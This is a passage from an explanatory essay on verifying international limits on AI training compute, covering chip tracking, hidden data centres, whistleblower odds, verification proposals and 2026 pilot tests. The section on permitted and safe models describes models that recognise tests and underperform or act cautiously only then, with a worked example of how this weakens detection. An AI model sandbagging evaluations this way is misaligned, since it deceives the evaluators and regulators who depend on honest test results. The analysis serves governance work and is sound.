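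The two sides would therefore have to measure the normal fault rate before they started, set a maximum and agree on how to investigate. Cankaya leaves the investigation out of the design because it is partly a political question.

### Sites that nobody declared

These checks work only at sites that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart propose finding other sites by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. MIRI's draft treaty also requires chip tracking.

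Existing records have large gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute, has added up public allegations of chips diverted to China or missing. By the end of 2025, the alleged total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total is higher, because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Working together at 40 per cent of peak speed, 300,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a day.

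Electricity records could reveal a large undeclared site, but a government might order the grid company to falsify them or give the site its own power station. Satellite images provide a separate check. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI uses them to estimate a data centre's cooling capacity. The true capacity can be twice the estimate or half of it, and researchers may miss sites below 100 megawatts. Using the earlier figure of 14 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 of them and perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reasonably recommends satellite images as only one of several tools.

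People who work on a secret project may be the best source of evidence about it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that whistleblower programmes are fairly simple and have precedents, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 200 people knew, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one would report it would be 87 per cent. If the government chose more loyal people, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, this would fall to 18 per cent. Intelligence agencies may also find a secret project, but other countries may find their claims hard to check.

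The chance of finding a hidden project is much harder to estimate than the chance of finding a false record at a declared site. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a slowdown by the United States and China, aims to have about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power declared and fitted with monitors, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, the other 1 per cent would be two million. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" in its modelling of covert projects and reports that the project's team members had different intuitions about them.

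### How soon could this work?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that training methods improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military work. It concludes that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI weapons would still be difficult to verify.

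A RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues from the same month describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but a cheat could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

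| | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Agreements to pool resources | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Commercial taps and optical parts, but not the full system |
| Needs development | Monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified | Secure chips, taps, sensors and ways to analyse their data | Tamper-resistant taps, the sealed room and defences against hidden signals |
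| Time | A few years of serious effort | Depends on research, pilots and attempts to break the system | Aims for deployment in weeks or months |
| Protection of secrets | Calculations that reveal only the result | Confidential analysis, limited to large-scale computing | Confidential data never leave the company's building |

They disagree mainly over whether rivals can ever trust the same machine. Harack and colleagues would have both sides verify a shared data centre, perhaps on neutral ground. Cankaya would largely give up on processors that both sides trust and instead compare the results of machines that each side trusts separately. Cankaya's approach might save years, but each side would have to accept its rival's computers in rooms that handle its most valuable data.

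The installation timetable and cost target in Cankaya's draft are design requirements, not measured results. The target is to keep the cost below 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. The draft does not settle how to install the taps securely or power them.

Scher and Thiergart suggest another way to retrofit existing chips. Each chip would get a secure processor, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

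None of this would help much with the smallest runs that MIRI's draft covers. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas 16 unregistered H100s could exceed MIRI's approval threshold in about two weeks.

### Tests in 2026

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

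Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo Design's account of the two projects includes no results.

Much of the other work has barely begun. *Fides*, a paper on an open-source software version of a network tap, cites Amodo's own review of 17 engineering tasks that the approach requires. Only four were active, and most of the others had not started or were not on track.

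Even if a test on one rack succeeded, a convincing trial would still need a working data centre and experts from a rival country. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in their Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

### Permitted models and safe models

Recomputation can prove that a data centre ran an approved model, but not whether the model should have been approved. Baker and colleagues stress that even if inspectors can verify a limit on computation or a test score, someone still has to work out whether that limit or score prevents the danger.

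Verification can at least ensure that testers receive the right model. Otherwise, a company might submit a weaker version and secretly run the dangerous one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The hashes of the tested model would then have to match those of the model in use. But the tests are still unreliable, and MIRI notes that in 2026 AI abilities were growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them.

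Test results are also weaker evidence if a model can recognise a test. Test questions may be neater than ordinary requests, mention companies that don't exist, or offer an unusually obvious chance to misbehave. Even if nobody tells it to cheat, a model that developers reward for doing well on such tests may learn to act cautiously, or to perform badly at a dangerous task, only when those signs are present.

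Suppose that 20 per cent of new models have a certain dangerous ability, and that a test detects it in 90 per cent of those models and raises no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance that a model has the ability falls to about 2 per cent. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and pass it, the test detects only 45 per cent of them, and the chance after a clean result rises to about 12 per cent. Repeating the test would help little, because the same models would probably recognise it again.

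Inspectors could also sample records of ordinary use, where a model has fewer signs that anyone is testing it. But even 3,000 samples with no forbidden answers would still be consistent with a rate of one in every thousand. That error rate hardly matters when checking a limit on computation, but a single answer that helps someone build a biological weapon could matter a great deal.

### What national bodies would still have to do

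Friedman objects that no such system removes the need for trust, because the parties still depend on declarations, monitoring hardware, inspectors and whoever settles disputes. National bodies would do much of this work, but they would need independence for only some of it.

A chip register mainly needs competent staff to record every sale, move, repair and disposal, and to notice when a company's figures don't add up. A ministry could run it, because foreign inspectors can test the register by sampling it and comparing it with manufacturers' records. As in nuclear accounting, the staff would need to be independent only of the companies whose chips they check.

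Inspectors need legal authority to enter a site. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the government seek a warrant from a judge if a site's owner refuses an inspection. The judge's independence protects the owner from an abusive search. But the law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention doesn't contain. An independent AI regulator could not overrule the president under such a law, so other countries would have to treat the refusal as a breach.

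Secure equipment requires a different kind of expertise. Each government must have specialists who can build computers it trusts and examine the ones its rival sends. These specialists would probably work for a defence or intelligence agency. Making them independent of the government would have little point, because their job is to protect its secrets. A country without such specialists would have to trust another country's equipment.

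Independence matters more when investigators have to explain why a check failed. National investigators cannot hide the failure, because the foreign government also knows about it, but they have the best access to the staff and machines that could explain it. Investigators with close ties to the company might blame every failure on faulty hardware, while independent ones would be more likely to expose a cheating company or province. If the national government had ordered the breach, foreign experts would need to join the investigation and examine the machines before anyone repaired or replaced them.

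Someone also has to decide which models a data centre may run. Cankaya's example treaty includes a list of approved models, and companies would lobby hard to get their models on it. If national bodies draw up the list, they need the same protection from capture by companies as a regulator that sets compute thresholds.
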